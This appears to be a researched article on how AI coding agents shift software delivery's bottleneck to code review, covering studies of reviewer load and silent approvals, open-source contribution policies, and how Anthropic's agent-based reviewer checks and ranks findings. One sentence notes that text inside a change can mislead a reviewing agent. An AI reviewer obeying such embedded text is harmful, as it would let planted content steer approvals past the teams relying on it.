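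Code can wait a long time for approval and still not be read closely. In the same survey, 82 percent of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understand the intent of such code without following every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests.

The figure was much higher in a survey by GitLab, which sells a platform for building and releasing software. IT Brew reports that 85 percent of the 1,528 professionals surveyed agreed that AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to "reviewing and validating it". This tells us less about review than LeadDev's 45 percent, because validation also includes testing and security checks, and because agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing one bottleneck over all the others. GitLab's report also lists compliance, security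 scanning, deployment and incident handling as places where work piles up.

### Other reasons the code doesn't ship

A team may be slow because nobody has decided what it should build. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, quality testing, legal compliance, infrastructure and release procedures as the steps that limited delivery, both before and since coding agents arrived. Jellyfish gives a similar list and adds that many firms were using AI for low-risk chores such as fixing old bugs, where even a large gain in speed produces few new features. It also suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on more testing or on tidying old code, which is useful but never appears as a finished feature.

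All of these could be true even if review is slow, and the standard measures of delivery don't distinguish between them. The measures used by DORA, a research programme at Google, include how often a team puts new code into production, how long a change takes to get there, and what share of these changes cause a failure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports no measurable organisation-level improvement in any of the three, despite gains for individual developers, and attributes this to the queue for review. If changes take as long as ever to reach production, review may be using up the time that agents save. But at a bank that releases every second Thursday, changes would still have to wait for the release date, however fast the reviewers were.

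Vendors' data are weaker evidence still, since they cover one company's customers and usually lack a comparison group. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other firms, examined 28 million runs. According to O'Reilly, it found heavy activity in the separate copies where developers prepare their changes, but flat or falling activity in the main shared code. A review bottleneck would produce this pattern, but so would failing tests, or developers trying several versions with an agent and discarding most of them. Review can also be one of several bottlenecks. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks, and she singled out CI as a growing strain.

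Jellyfish's data can support opposite conclusions about review delay, depending on what is measured and when. When the company announced the first version of the Harvard research, it said its own data showed pull requests moving through faster and cycle times shrinking. Chen and Stratton's later versions, which also used Jellyfish data, found that review took much longer after firms adopted agents. The two statements need not conflict, because the announcement was about AI coding tools in general, and agents have since become a larger part of them.

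No change to the review process would remove the limit set by demand. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores and measured how much people used them. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by the middle of 2026. The number of new Android apps in Google's store recovered somewhat after years of decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent.

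These apps had already passed whatever review their makers gave them, so a shortage of reviewers can't explain why so few people used them. The apps may be poor, or they may be good but hard to find among so many others. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. The finding doesn't apply directly to the firms in the Harvard study, because many of their Jira issues will be for products that already have customers. But it does mean that the amount of software people use is a bad measure of how well review is working.

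Of the two large studies, Chen and Stratton's comes closer to isolating review, because it measures review directly and compares firms that adopted agents with firms that had not yet done so. It finds that review slowed after adoption. This is good evidence that agents lengthen review, but weaker evidence that review explains the whole gap between a 36 percent rise in pull requests and a 14 percent rise in finished work, since testing or product decisions could have slowed in the same months. A firmer test would compare firms that adopted agents at the same time but had very different numbers of qualified reviewers. If review is the main constraint, firms with reviewers to spare should have shipped much more of their extra code.

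### Two paths to 2031

Chen and Stratton also used a model of software production to project output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent. Woodruff worries less about the forecast than about its effect on managers, who will see that faster approval raises output and may speed it up by having people approve code they haven't understood.

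The first projection resembles the ceiling in Amdahl's law. The second estimates the value of removing that limit, assuming no other limit takes its place. For output to more than quadruple, firms would also need that much more software worth building and the capacity to test and release it. If any of these ran short, faster review would be worth much less than the difference between the two projections.

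## How do human reviewers respond to the extra load?

A reviewer with too many changes to read can approve them faster, read only the most important parts, or try to reduce the number that arrive. Researchers have found all three responses, often on the same team. Faster approval is the hardest to judge from outside, because the record of an approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

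### Approval without a comment

The most detailed account comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

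By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Total pull request volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The remaining human reviews also became less likely to include a written comment. In one study, the median reviewer's silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without writing anything, roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

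Reviewers did more in total, even though these percentages make it look as if they did less. The table shows the shares adjusted for the growth in volume, with 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 before the mandate. The numbers are rough because the shares and the volume don't come from exactly the same months.

| What a human did | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
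| Approved silently | 50 | about 145 |
| Did not review | 11 | about 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Some of that increase came from company policy rather than fatigue, because late in the period the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

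A reviewer who silently approves a pull request may have read every line and found nothing to say, and half of this company's pull requests were already approved silently before the mandate. The doubling of each reviewer's load is more worrying, because reading time probably didn't keep up, though He and colleagues did not measure it. If the company had put 43 percent more labour into review, as Chen and Stratton estimate for firms that adopt agents, its reviewers would still have had less than half as much time per pull request as before.

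He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality at the company. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But both measures are coarse and could have missed a gradual decline. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Reverts also don't capture outages or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

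### Slower and thinner at the same time

Chen and Stratton found the apparent opposite, that review takes longer and draws more comments after firms adopt agents. He et al. found both patterns inside one company. They compared pull requests labeled "created by AI" with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge. They didn't go through more rounds of correction, so the delay probably came more from waiting and discussion than from rework.

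The slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and that figure then fell because fewer changes went through careful review. Careful review itself was still slower in 2026 than before the surge. Among pull requests on which a person had written a comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

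A firm can therefore have slower reviews with more comments on the changes that people read, and also more changes that nobody reads. The effect on the average depends on how many changes nobody reads. In the Harvard data people still did most of the reviewing, whereas this company was unusually committed to AI and did not limit spending on it. Review bots also wrote about half of all comments at this company, and He and colleagues excluded them. If Chen and Stratton's count includes any bot comments, it overstates the increase in comments from people.

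### Habit or better code?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether individual reviewers on GitHub scrutinized agents' pull requests less over time. It compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed such pull requests at least ten times between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell by half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a longer queue.

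By June, reviewers were approving agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than people's. The changes had not become smaller. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, and they argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But the number of comments depends on what reviewers find as well as how closely they look, so better code would also lead them to approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

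They have one good argument that better code isn't the whole explanation. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the date did. But many people on GitHub review the output of agents they run themselves, and with experience they may learn to set clearer tasks and get code that needs fewer corrections. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant known faults in agents' changes and count how many each reviewer catches at first and after gaining experience.

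### Do public projects read what agents send?

Two studies of GitHub seem to disagree about how often anyone reviews an agent's pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026. The share for human-written ones stayed at about 14 percent.

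The dates explain part of the gap. Duma and colleagues used the same dataset as Yu and colleagues, which ends in July 2025, when the rate Agarwal and colleagues measured was still high. The choice of projects explains more. Agarwal and colleagues sampled only projects that had both human and agent pull requests. When Duma and colleagues limited their data similarly, the share of agents' pull requests with no review dropped to 28.9 percent, below the 34.5 percent for people's.

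The two studies also counted differently. Duma and colleagues included pull requests that never merged, and they treated a silent approval as no review because they couldn't tell the two apart. The figures for human-written pull requests suggest how much such choices matter. In projects with both human-written and agent-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found no visible human reviewer on 69 percent of the human-written ones, about five times the 14 percent that Agarwal and colleagues found. Timing can't explain the gap, because the 14 percent figure barely changed during the period. The levels in the two studies are therefore not comparable, but the fall that Agarwal and colleagues measured is probably real, because they used one method throughout the nine months.

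The review rate is less reassuring than it looks because it includes changes that only the person who ran the agent looked at. Averaged across projects and the whole period, these made up 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only human in the thread 21.5 percent of the time. A second person took part in about 25 percent of the agents' pull requests and 48 percent of the human-written ones.

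Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether this review is independent depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reader, and agents' code gets more independent review than people's code ever did. If the agent is a tool, that person is checking their own work. The first view has some merit for finding mistakes, since someone who didn't write the code may notice what the agent missed. But only one person knows about each change, which is not enough for a project that wants two.

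Maintainers also seem to choose which changes to merge without review based on the type of change. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the rate of unreviewed merges for agents' pull requests was 69 percent for tests, 41 percent for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 percent for bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was 8 to 14 percent for every type.

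### Leaving the lines to machines

Reviewers who can't read everything may decide to look for different things. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, at a large multinational software company where AI tools are widely available. The four authors, three of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers, most with very heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026.

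In the survey, 71 percent said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Reviewers can make this shift because AI catches small faults before they look at the code, which several interviewees welcomed. They also have to make it, because they do not have time to read so many lines. Fifty-six percent said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. For example, an agent may add code for a situation that will never arise, and the reviewer has to work out whether anyone wanted it.

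More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance. An agent can build a working version in the time a meeting would take, so authors and reviewers may first discuss the idea in the pull request. Disagreeing with the design is awkward by then, because the code already exists and passes its tests.

GitHub comments suggest that people reviewing agents' code are also partly directing the next draft. In the projects with both human and agent authors, Duma and colleagues found that 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written pull requests. The feedback may improve the code, but no junior colleague learns from it, and 62 percent of respondents in the survey by Newman and colleagues said that review now feels less like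 mentoring.

The interviewees complained most about authors who had not read their own code. One recalled asking an author why a change worked as it did and being told that AI had written it and the author had left it alone. The survey offers weaker support for this complaint. 49 percent of respondents said authors who can't explain a change have become more common, while 26 percent said they have become less common. Only 24 percent encounter the problem in at least half of their reviews.

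Reviewers could once save effort by knowing the author, since a change from a careful senior engineer often needed only a quick look. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get, because nobody can tell how much the named author contributed. This may be one reason review is tiring. Over half of the respondents said it drains them more than before, and 47 percent said that reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common, while 19 percent said they had become less common.

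The survey also found that missing context in descriptions had become less of a problem and that authors less often failed to act on comments. The interviewees reported more trouble with authors than the survey respondents did, probably because Newman and colleagues chose most interviewees for their heavy workloads. The worst of the burden seems to fall on a small group of senior reviewers, so a company that looks only at survey averages could underestimate it.

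The survey also found no sign that AI review relieved the pressure. Although 78 percent of respondents said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster, those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. The most likely reason is that overloaded people are keener to try it. One interviewee, for example, built a review agent after seeing that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The result shows that a company can adopt AI review almost universally and still have reviewers who can't keep up, but not that AI review is useless, because the people who used it might have been worse off without it.

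Focusing on design seems a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention, but the study did not measure whether they became better at reviewing design. Reviewers who don't read the code line by line may also learn less about it. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase.

### Making authors do more first

Reviewers can also refuse a change until its author has done more of the work. Newman and colleagues asked people which measures they had used or seen at work and which two had helped most. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first, because few people can vote for a measure that few teams have tried.

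| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Chosen by those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author reviews the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | about 66% |
| Author explains intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | about 72% |
| Change must be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% | about 37% |
| Size or complexity limit | 18% | 11% | about 61% |
| Author explains how AI was used and what they understand | 18% | 10% | about 56% |

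The size limit ties for seventh in votes among the survey's 14 measures, but people who have worked with a size limit favor it nearly as much as self-review. These are opinions, and no one has tested whether the measures shorten queues or catch more faults.

The queue model suggests why self-review might help. Suppose a reviewer can do ten reviews a day and seven new changes arrive daily. If reviewers send back 25 percent of the changes they review, as they did after firms adopted agents in the Harvard study's August data, a change spends an average of 2 days in review. If self-review brought that share back to the 13 percent seen before adoption, the average would be 0.6 days. Self-review takes up some of the time the agent saved the author, but the author knows what the change was for and so should be able to read it faster than a colleague could.

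Code authors may also skip running a review agent before they open a pull request if nobody checks. One engineering manager in the interviews asks everyone to run the team's agent first, then runs it again afterwards to see whether they did. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring AI review before any human review, but add that this alone may not free reviewers for larger questions, because authors and reviewers look for different things.

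Size limits address the most common complaint in the survey, which was oversized changes. Sixty percent of respondents said these had become more frequent, and 13 percent said they had become less frequent. Pull requests also grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, from a median of 35 lines to 61. Splitting a large change to fit a limit makes each piece easier to understand, as long as the pieces make sense separately.

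Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 people with review experience in 31 countries what they require before they start reviewing an AI-written change. Two thirds wanted it to pass its tests first, and 57 percent wanted a clear description. Evidence that a known person would maintain the code mattered to 42 percent, and 32 percent wanted an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19 percent applied the same criteria regardless of who had written the change. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to the reviewer when an author leaves out the reasons, testing or ownership.

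Requiring a named owner can be a formality if the owner hasn't read the code. The rule is more effective if the owner must answer questions about the code before the reviewer starts, since an owner who can't explain it will find the answers hard to fake.

Requiring code authors to disclose their use of AI takes little effort, but reviewers disagree about its value. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said disclosure helped them know which mistakes to look for, while others found the labels useless because most changes now mix human and AI work. Disclosure can also count against the author. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, various changes that had passed their tests. For refactoring, 52 percent were willing if a human had written it and 20 percent if AI had. Rahman and colleagues warn that the order and wording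 of the questions probably exaggerated the gap. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), another paper on a survey of 239 practitioners, also reports that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. Authors who expect that reaction have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, so a rule about evidence and ownership that applies to everyone is easier to enforce than a rule about tools.

Reviewers' stated caution is also hard to reconcile with the GitHub records, which show that by mid-2025 people approved agents' changes more readily than human-written ones. The records are older than the survey and cover actual decisions, including those on small or familiar changes, while the survey asked about hypothetical ones. Reviewers may also intend to be stricter than they manage to be at the end of a long queue.

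Inside a company, all these rules compete with authors' targets. The company in He and colleagues' study measured its success in merged pull requests, and one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned needing to merge three a week. An author with such a target is better off sending the next change early than spending an hour on the last one. Unless managers also give credit for review, or stop counting pull requests, the rules depend on goodwill.

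### Closing the door to strangers

The problem is harder for open-source maintainers because anyone on the internet can send them pull requests. The sender spends a few minutes with an agent and may never return, but the maintainer, often a volunteer, has to read the code and look after it for years. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of respondents called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers at least a minor problem, and 26 percent called them a major one.

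Armin Ronacher, the open-source developer who wrote *The Final Bottleneck*, favours automatically closing pull requests from strangers, as the project Pi does, partly because a person is still responsible for what a project merges. Closing them unread also shortens the wait for everyone else.

Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required disclosure. Most of these projects accept AI but want a person to be responsible for the contribution. But in a later analysis of 281 policies, the most common countermeasure was closing pull requests aggressively.

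Individual reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey were gentler with newcomers they suspected of sending AI output without much thought. Only 13 percent would close the pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. More would first ask the person to show that they understood the change (56 percent) or to discuss the problem with the maintainers before sending any code (38 percent). Respondents may have wanted to appear fair, and it is easier to be patient in a questionnaire than when many pull requests are waiting.

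A project that turns away casual contributors loses little code in the short run. Rahman and colleagues cite an older study by Pinto and colleagues, in which casual contributors were 49 percent of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7 percent of the commits. The larger risk is losing future maintainers, since regular contributors have to start with a first change. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30 percent of people whose pull requests had failed said that the experience put them off. Afroz and colleagues estimate that the merge rate for one-time contributors is now 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Stricter maintainers or worse contributions could explain the difference, but only stricter review would hurt honest beginners.

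Honest newcomers can't easily prove themselves in advance. When Rahman and colleagues asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written change credible, 82 percent of respondents gave high weight to a professional response to the first feedback, 81 percent to good evidence of testing, and only 23 percent to an active GitHub profile. The best sign of a serious contributor therefore appears only after a maintainer has read the change and replied. A filter applied before anyone reads the change has to rely on weaker signs, such as past activity, which a beginner lacks, or a polished description, which any agent can write.

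Asking people to discuss the problem before they send code is a reasonable compromise. A maintainer can read a short proposal in a minute or two and turn down unwanted features before anyone builds them. Agents can write proposals too, so maintainers spend less time on each stranger but still hear from just as many. Some respondents would also limit how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open at a time, which hardly affects a beginner with a single fix.

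Rahman and colleagues argue that closing a pull request can be fair if the contributor learns what is missing and how to reopen it. A project can send that message automatically, so it takes the maintainers almost no effort. A beginner who cares about the fix can add the missing test and try again, while someone who has sent agents' output to fifty projects probably won't bother.

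## How do AI code reviewers work, and what do they miss?

A team whose reviewers can't keep up may hand part of the reading to an AI reviewer, one or more AI agents that read a proposed change and report problems in it. About four in five firms in the Harvard data had adopted such a tool by November 2026, but the survey by Newman and colleagues found no sign that AI review eased the queue. AI reviewers find real bugs that people overlook, and Anthropic's engineers rarely mark its reviewer's findings as wrong. There is much less evidence about the bugs they miss. A person who still reads every change may catch those bugs, but if a clean AI review counts as approval, nobody looks for them before the merge.

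### From the diff to the comments

The first AI reviewers built on large language models did little more than write feedback on the changed lines. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from later agent reviewers, which can also fetch other project files, run development tools and check a suspected problem before reporting it.

Many bugs can't be seen in the diff alone. Suppose the developer at the online shop changes the delivery-fee function so that it returns cents instead of euros. Every line she changed is correct, but the invoice page, in a file she didn't touch, still treats the number as euros and charges customers a hundred times too much. A reviewer has to find everything that uses the function to notice the problem.

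Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, released a preview of an agent reviewer called Code Review in March 2026. The launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, explains how the reviewer works, and the documentation, *Code Review*, gives more detail.

A review starts when someone opens a pull request, but a team can also have it run again after every update, or only on request. The agents read the diff, the surrounding code, and two instruction files that the team may keep in its repository. One gives general advice to any agent working on the project. The other applies only to reviews and can set rules, such as requiring a test with certain kinds of new code. Text in the change can mislead a reviewing agent, because the model reads it together with its instructions.

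Several agents then search at the same time, each for a different kind of problem, such as logic errors, security holes or unusual inputs. For the delivery fee, one agent might trace what happens when the basket is empty while another looks for code that still expects euros. Large or complex changes get more agents and a closer reading.

Many of the suspected bugs these searches find may not be real. For example, an agent might report that an empty basket causes a division by zero, although the checkout page never lets an empty basket reach the division. The system therefore makes a second pass, in which it checks each suspected bug against what the code does and drops those that fail the check.

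Two measures describe how well this works:

precision = real bugs reported / all findings reported

recall = real bugs reported / all real bugs in the code

Suppose the code contains 50 bugs, and the search flags 100 suspected bugs, of which 40 are real and 60 are false alarms. Precision is 40 percent and recall is 80 percent. If the second pass keeps 90 percent of the real bugs and 5 percent of the false alarms, the reviewer reports 36 bugs and 3 false alarms. Precision rises to 92 percent, but recall falls to 72 percent because the second pass also discards four real bugs.

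The Claude Code team has several verifying agents vote on each finding (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). In the example, a majority vote among three verifiers would keep about 39 of the 40 real bugs and on average less than one false alarm. This assumes the verifiers make mistakes independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single verifier.

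The system then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings as "important" (bugs worth fixing before the merge), "nits" (minor points) or "pre-existing" (bugs that were in the code before the change). It posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line, with an explanation of how it checked the problem. Developers can rate a comment with a thumbs up or down, and Anthropic uses the ratings to adjust the reviewer.

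Code Review does not approve or block changes by itself. If a review crashes, times out or exceeds the monthly budget, the developer can still merge. A team that wants serious findings to block a merge has to add its own CI rule, and the rule must distinguish a review that found nothing from one that never ran.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Before Anthropic used Code Review on its own code, 16 percent of its pull requests received substantive review comments. With the tool running on nearly every pull request, 54 percent did. These figures measure how often pull requests receive such comments, not the reviewer's precision or recall. A reviewer that raised a doubtful point on every change would score 100 percent, so the increase is valuable only if most of the comments are right.

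As evidence that the findings are right, Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of them as incorrect. This is a measure of precision, but it depends on how many findings the engineers judged. If they judged one finding in twenty and called 15 percent of those wrong, they would have marked only 0.75 percent of all findings as incorrect. Ignoring a bad finding leaves the same record as agreeing with it. The 1 percent figure alone therefore can't establish that precision is high, though it may be, and Anthropic reports that its engineers largely agree with the findings.

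The tool reported issues on 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and on 31 percent of those with fewer than 50 lines, averaging 0.5. That is at least one issue per 100 lines in the small changes and at most one per 133 lines in the large ones. Large changes may contain fewer faults per line, for instance because much of their code is repetitive. The agents may also search large changes less thoroughly, as human reviewers do.

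The announcement gives no figure for recall, but Anthropic describes two bugs that people would probably have missed. In one, a one-line change to a running service looked routine but would have stopped the service from authenticating users. The engineer fixed it before merging and said afterwards that they would not have noticed it. In the other, the tool reviewed changes to the encryption code of TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, and found an older bug in adjacent code that silently wiped a store of encryption keys. These cases show that the tool can find subtle bugs, including some outside the diff, but not what share of them it finds.

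A review took about 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, so reviewing each one once would cost $660 to $1,100 per developer per month. Repeating the review after every update would multiply that cost. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review pays for itself by saving 12 minutes of it. Some developers quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* doubted that the price and the wait would suit teams with many changes.

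Anthropic has since made Code Review faster. *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍* (林, 2026) reported that most reviews finished in 6 to 10 minutes when the company opened the tool to all its business customers in October. The article also says that Anthropic improved error detection, but its percentages for findings date from March and describe the slower version, so they don't show whether the faster one finds as many bugs. Saving ten minutes makes little difference to a change that then waits a day for a person, though it helps an agent that has to go through several rounds of review.

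### Problems outside the search

Some problems go unreported because the tool isn't set to look for them. By default, Code Review checks for bugs that would break the running software and ignores formatting and missing tests. This is a sensible way to avoid trivial comments, but a team that treats a clean result as a full review would lose some of what human reviewers contribute. Bacchelli and Bird found that twice as many review comments at Microsoft were about improvements unrelated to correctness as were about defects.

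An AI reviewer also can't check a change against a requirement that nobody wrote down. Suppose the shop offers free delivery on orders over 50 euros, and a customer's basket costs 55 euros before a discount and 48 after it. The code can apply the limit before or after the discount, and either version can run without errors and pass its tests. Only someone who knows what the shop promised its customers can say which is the bug. The team could put the rule in its instruction files, but somebody would first have to notice it was missing. The reviewers in the survey by Newman and colleagues now spend more of their effort on this kind of question, which suggests that AI and human review partly cover different problems.

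Looking beyond the diff uncovered the TrueNAS bug, but it can also hold up a small change over old problems that its author didn't cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. Labelling old bugs as pre-existing lets the author merge and leave them for later, but somebody still has to decide who will fix them.

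### When the reviewer also fixes and approves

The March version only commented. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two new agents, both still in testing. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes both agents. PR Steward repairs failing checks, resolves merge conflicts and responds to review comments, but can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals applies a policy the team has written and can approve routine changes if the policy allows.

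Teams can now choose a quick, standard or deep review for each repository. Developers who run the reviewer themselves can also set its effort from low to maximum. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the low setting shows only the findings the reviewer is surest of, while higher settings add less certain ones, so the low setting favours precision and higher settings favour recall. A developer about to ask a busy colleague for a review may want the low setting, to avoid arguing over false alarms. Recall matters more if no person will read the change afterwards.

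Osmani also describes a /ship command that opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings Claude judges valid and watches for further comments for up to seven days. Claude may therefore write the code, review it, decide which findings are valid and fix them. This spares the developer many small interruptions, but fewer steps involve anyone who might disagree with Claude.

When agents respond to other agents' reviews, they can also get stuck in a loop, because every fix is new code that needs another review. If each review has a 50 percent chance of raising something new, whether a real bug or a false alarm, the process takes two rounds on average. At 90 percent it takes ten. InfoQ reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds overnight. At the public product's average price, fifty rounds would cost $750 to $1,250. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026),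 a developer's commentary on Anthropic's process, reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This limit saves money, but any bug that only a later round would have found has to be caught elsewhere.

The loop also makes it harder to tell whether comments are useful. Anthropic's customers can see how often developers accept the reviewer's findings. When people make that decision, the acceptance rate is only rough evidence of precision, because a developer may apply an unnecessary suggestion to avoid an argument or postpone a correct one. When an agent decides, the rate mostly measures how often that agent agrees with the reviewer, and a mistake they share would raise it just as a correct finding would.

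Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in a mode that records its decisions without approving anything, so they can compare those decisions with their reviewers' decisions. A high rate of agreement can be misleading here too. Before the firms in the Harvard study adopted agents, their reviewers sent back 13 percent of changes, according to the August data. A program that approved everything would have agreed with them 87 percent of the time. A team should look mainly at the changes that people rejected and count how many the program would have approved. Even then, the comparison can only show that the program matches the team's reviewers, who also miss bugs.

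Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) warns that the product may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities and other issues. Every maker of a review tool could say the same. A team deciding which approvals to automate needs to know how many issues the tool misses.

### Testing reviewers on known bugs

To measure recall, researchers need code with known bugs. They can collect old changes that turned out to have bugs, label the bugs, run the reviewer on each change as it was before the fix, and count how many of the labelled bugs it reports. They can also plant bugs themselves.

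When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, CodeRabbit tested it on the first kind of measure, recall on labelled bugs. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that Astra caught about 4 percent more labelled bugs. That suggests progress, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many bugs Astra still misses, since a 4 percent gain could take a reviewer from 50 bugs in a hundred to 52, or from 75 to 78. CodeRabbit sells reviews that run on such models, so its result is more useful for comparing models than for judging how far to trust them.

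According to paddo, Anthropic's Claude Code team turns every incident into a test case for its AI reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. This is good practice because the test cases are bugs that got past all the earlier checks and caused harm. But the score can't cover bugs that nobody has noticed yet. A team that adjusts its reviewer using old incidents also needs to test it on new ones, or it may only be teaching the reviewer to recognise the old ones.

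Missing labels also make measured precision too low. If a reviewer reports a real bug that nobody had labelled, an automatic score counts it as a false alarm. Someone has to check the unexpected findings by hand, which the labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

A team can also estimate how many bugs it missed, without knowing them in advance, the way ecologists count fish in a lake. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 real bugs, another finds 30 in the same code, and 24 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second reviewer's 30 bugs, or 80 percent. If the first reviewer also found 80 percent of all the bugs in the code, there are 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total. Together the two reviewers found 46, so about 4 remain.

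The estimate works only if the two reviewers miss bugs independently. If the code contains ten more bugs that neither reviewer can see, their lists would be unchanged, and the team would still estimate that 4 bugs remain when the true number is 14.

### Faster decisions on GitHub

Zhong and colleagues studied the use of AI reviewers on a much larger scale, though they didn't measure precision or recall. They examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. Each project had at least 400 reviewed pull requests in each of three periods: one without AI review, one with the earlier language-model reviewers, and one with agents. The table compares the first period with the last for three groups of projects.

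| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | Pull requests an agent reviewed | Days to a decision per 1,000 lines | Pull requests with a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 36% | 8.5 → 6.0 | 83.8% → 85.8% |
| Quickly, with the earlier reviewers | 22% | 93% | 5.4 → 5.3 | 83.6% → 88.0% |
| Quickly, once agents arrived | 32% | 76% | 10.4 → 5.9 | 81.0% → 83.5% |

Decisions became significantly faster in the first and third groups, while warning signs increased significantly only in the second. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents are associated with faster but not better review.

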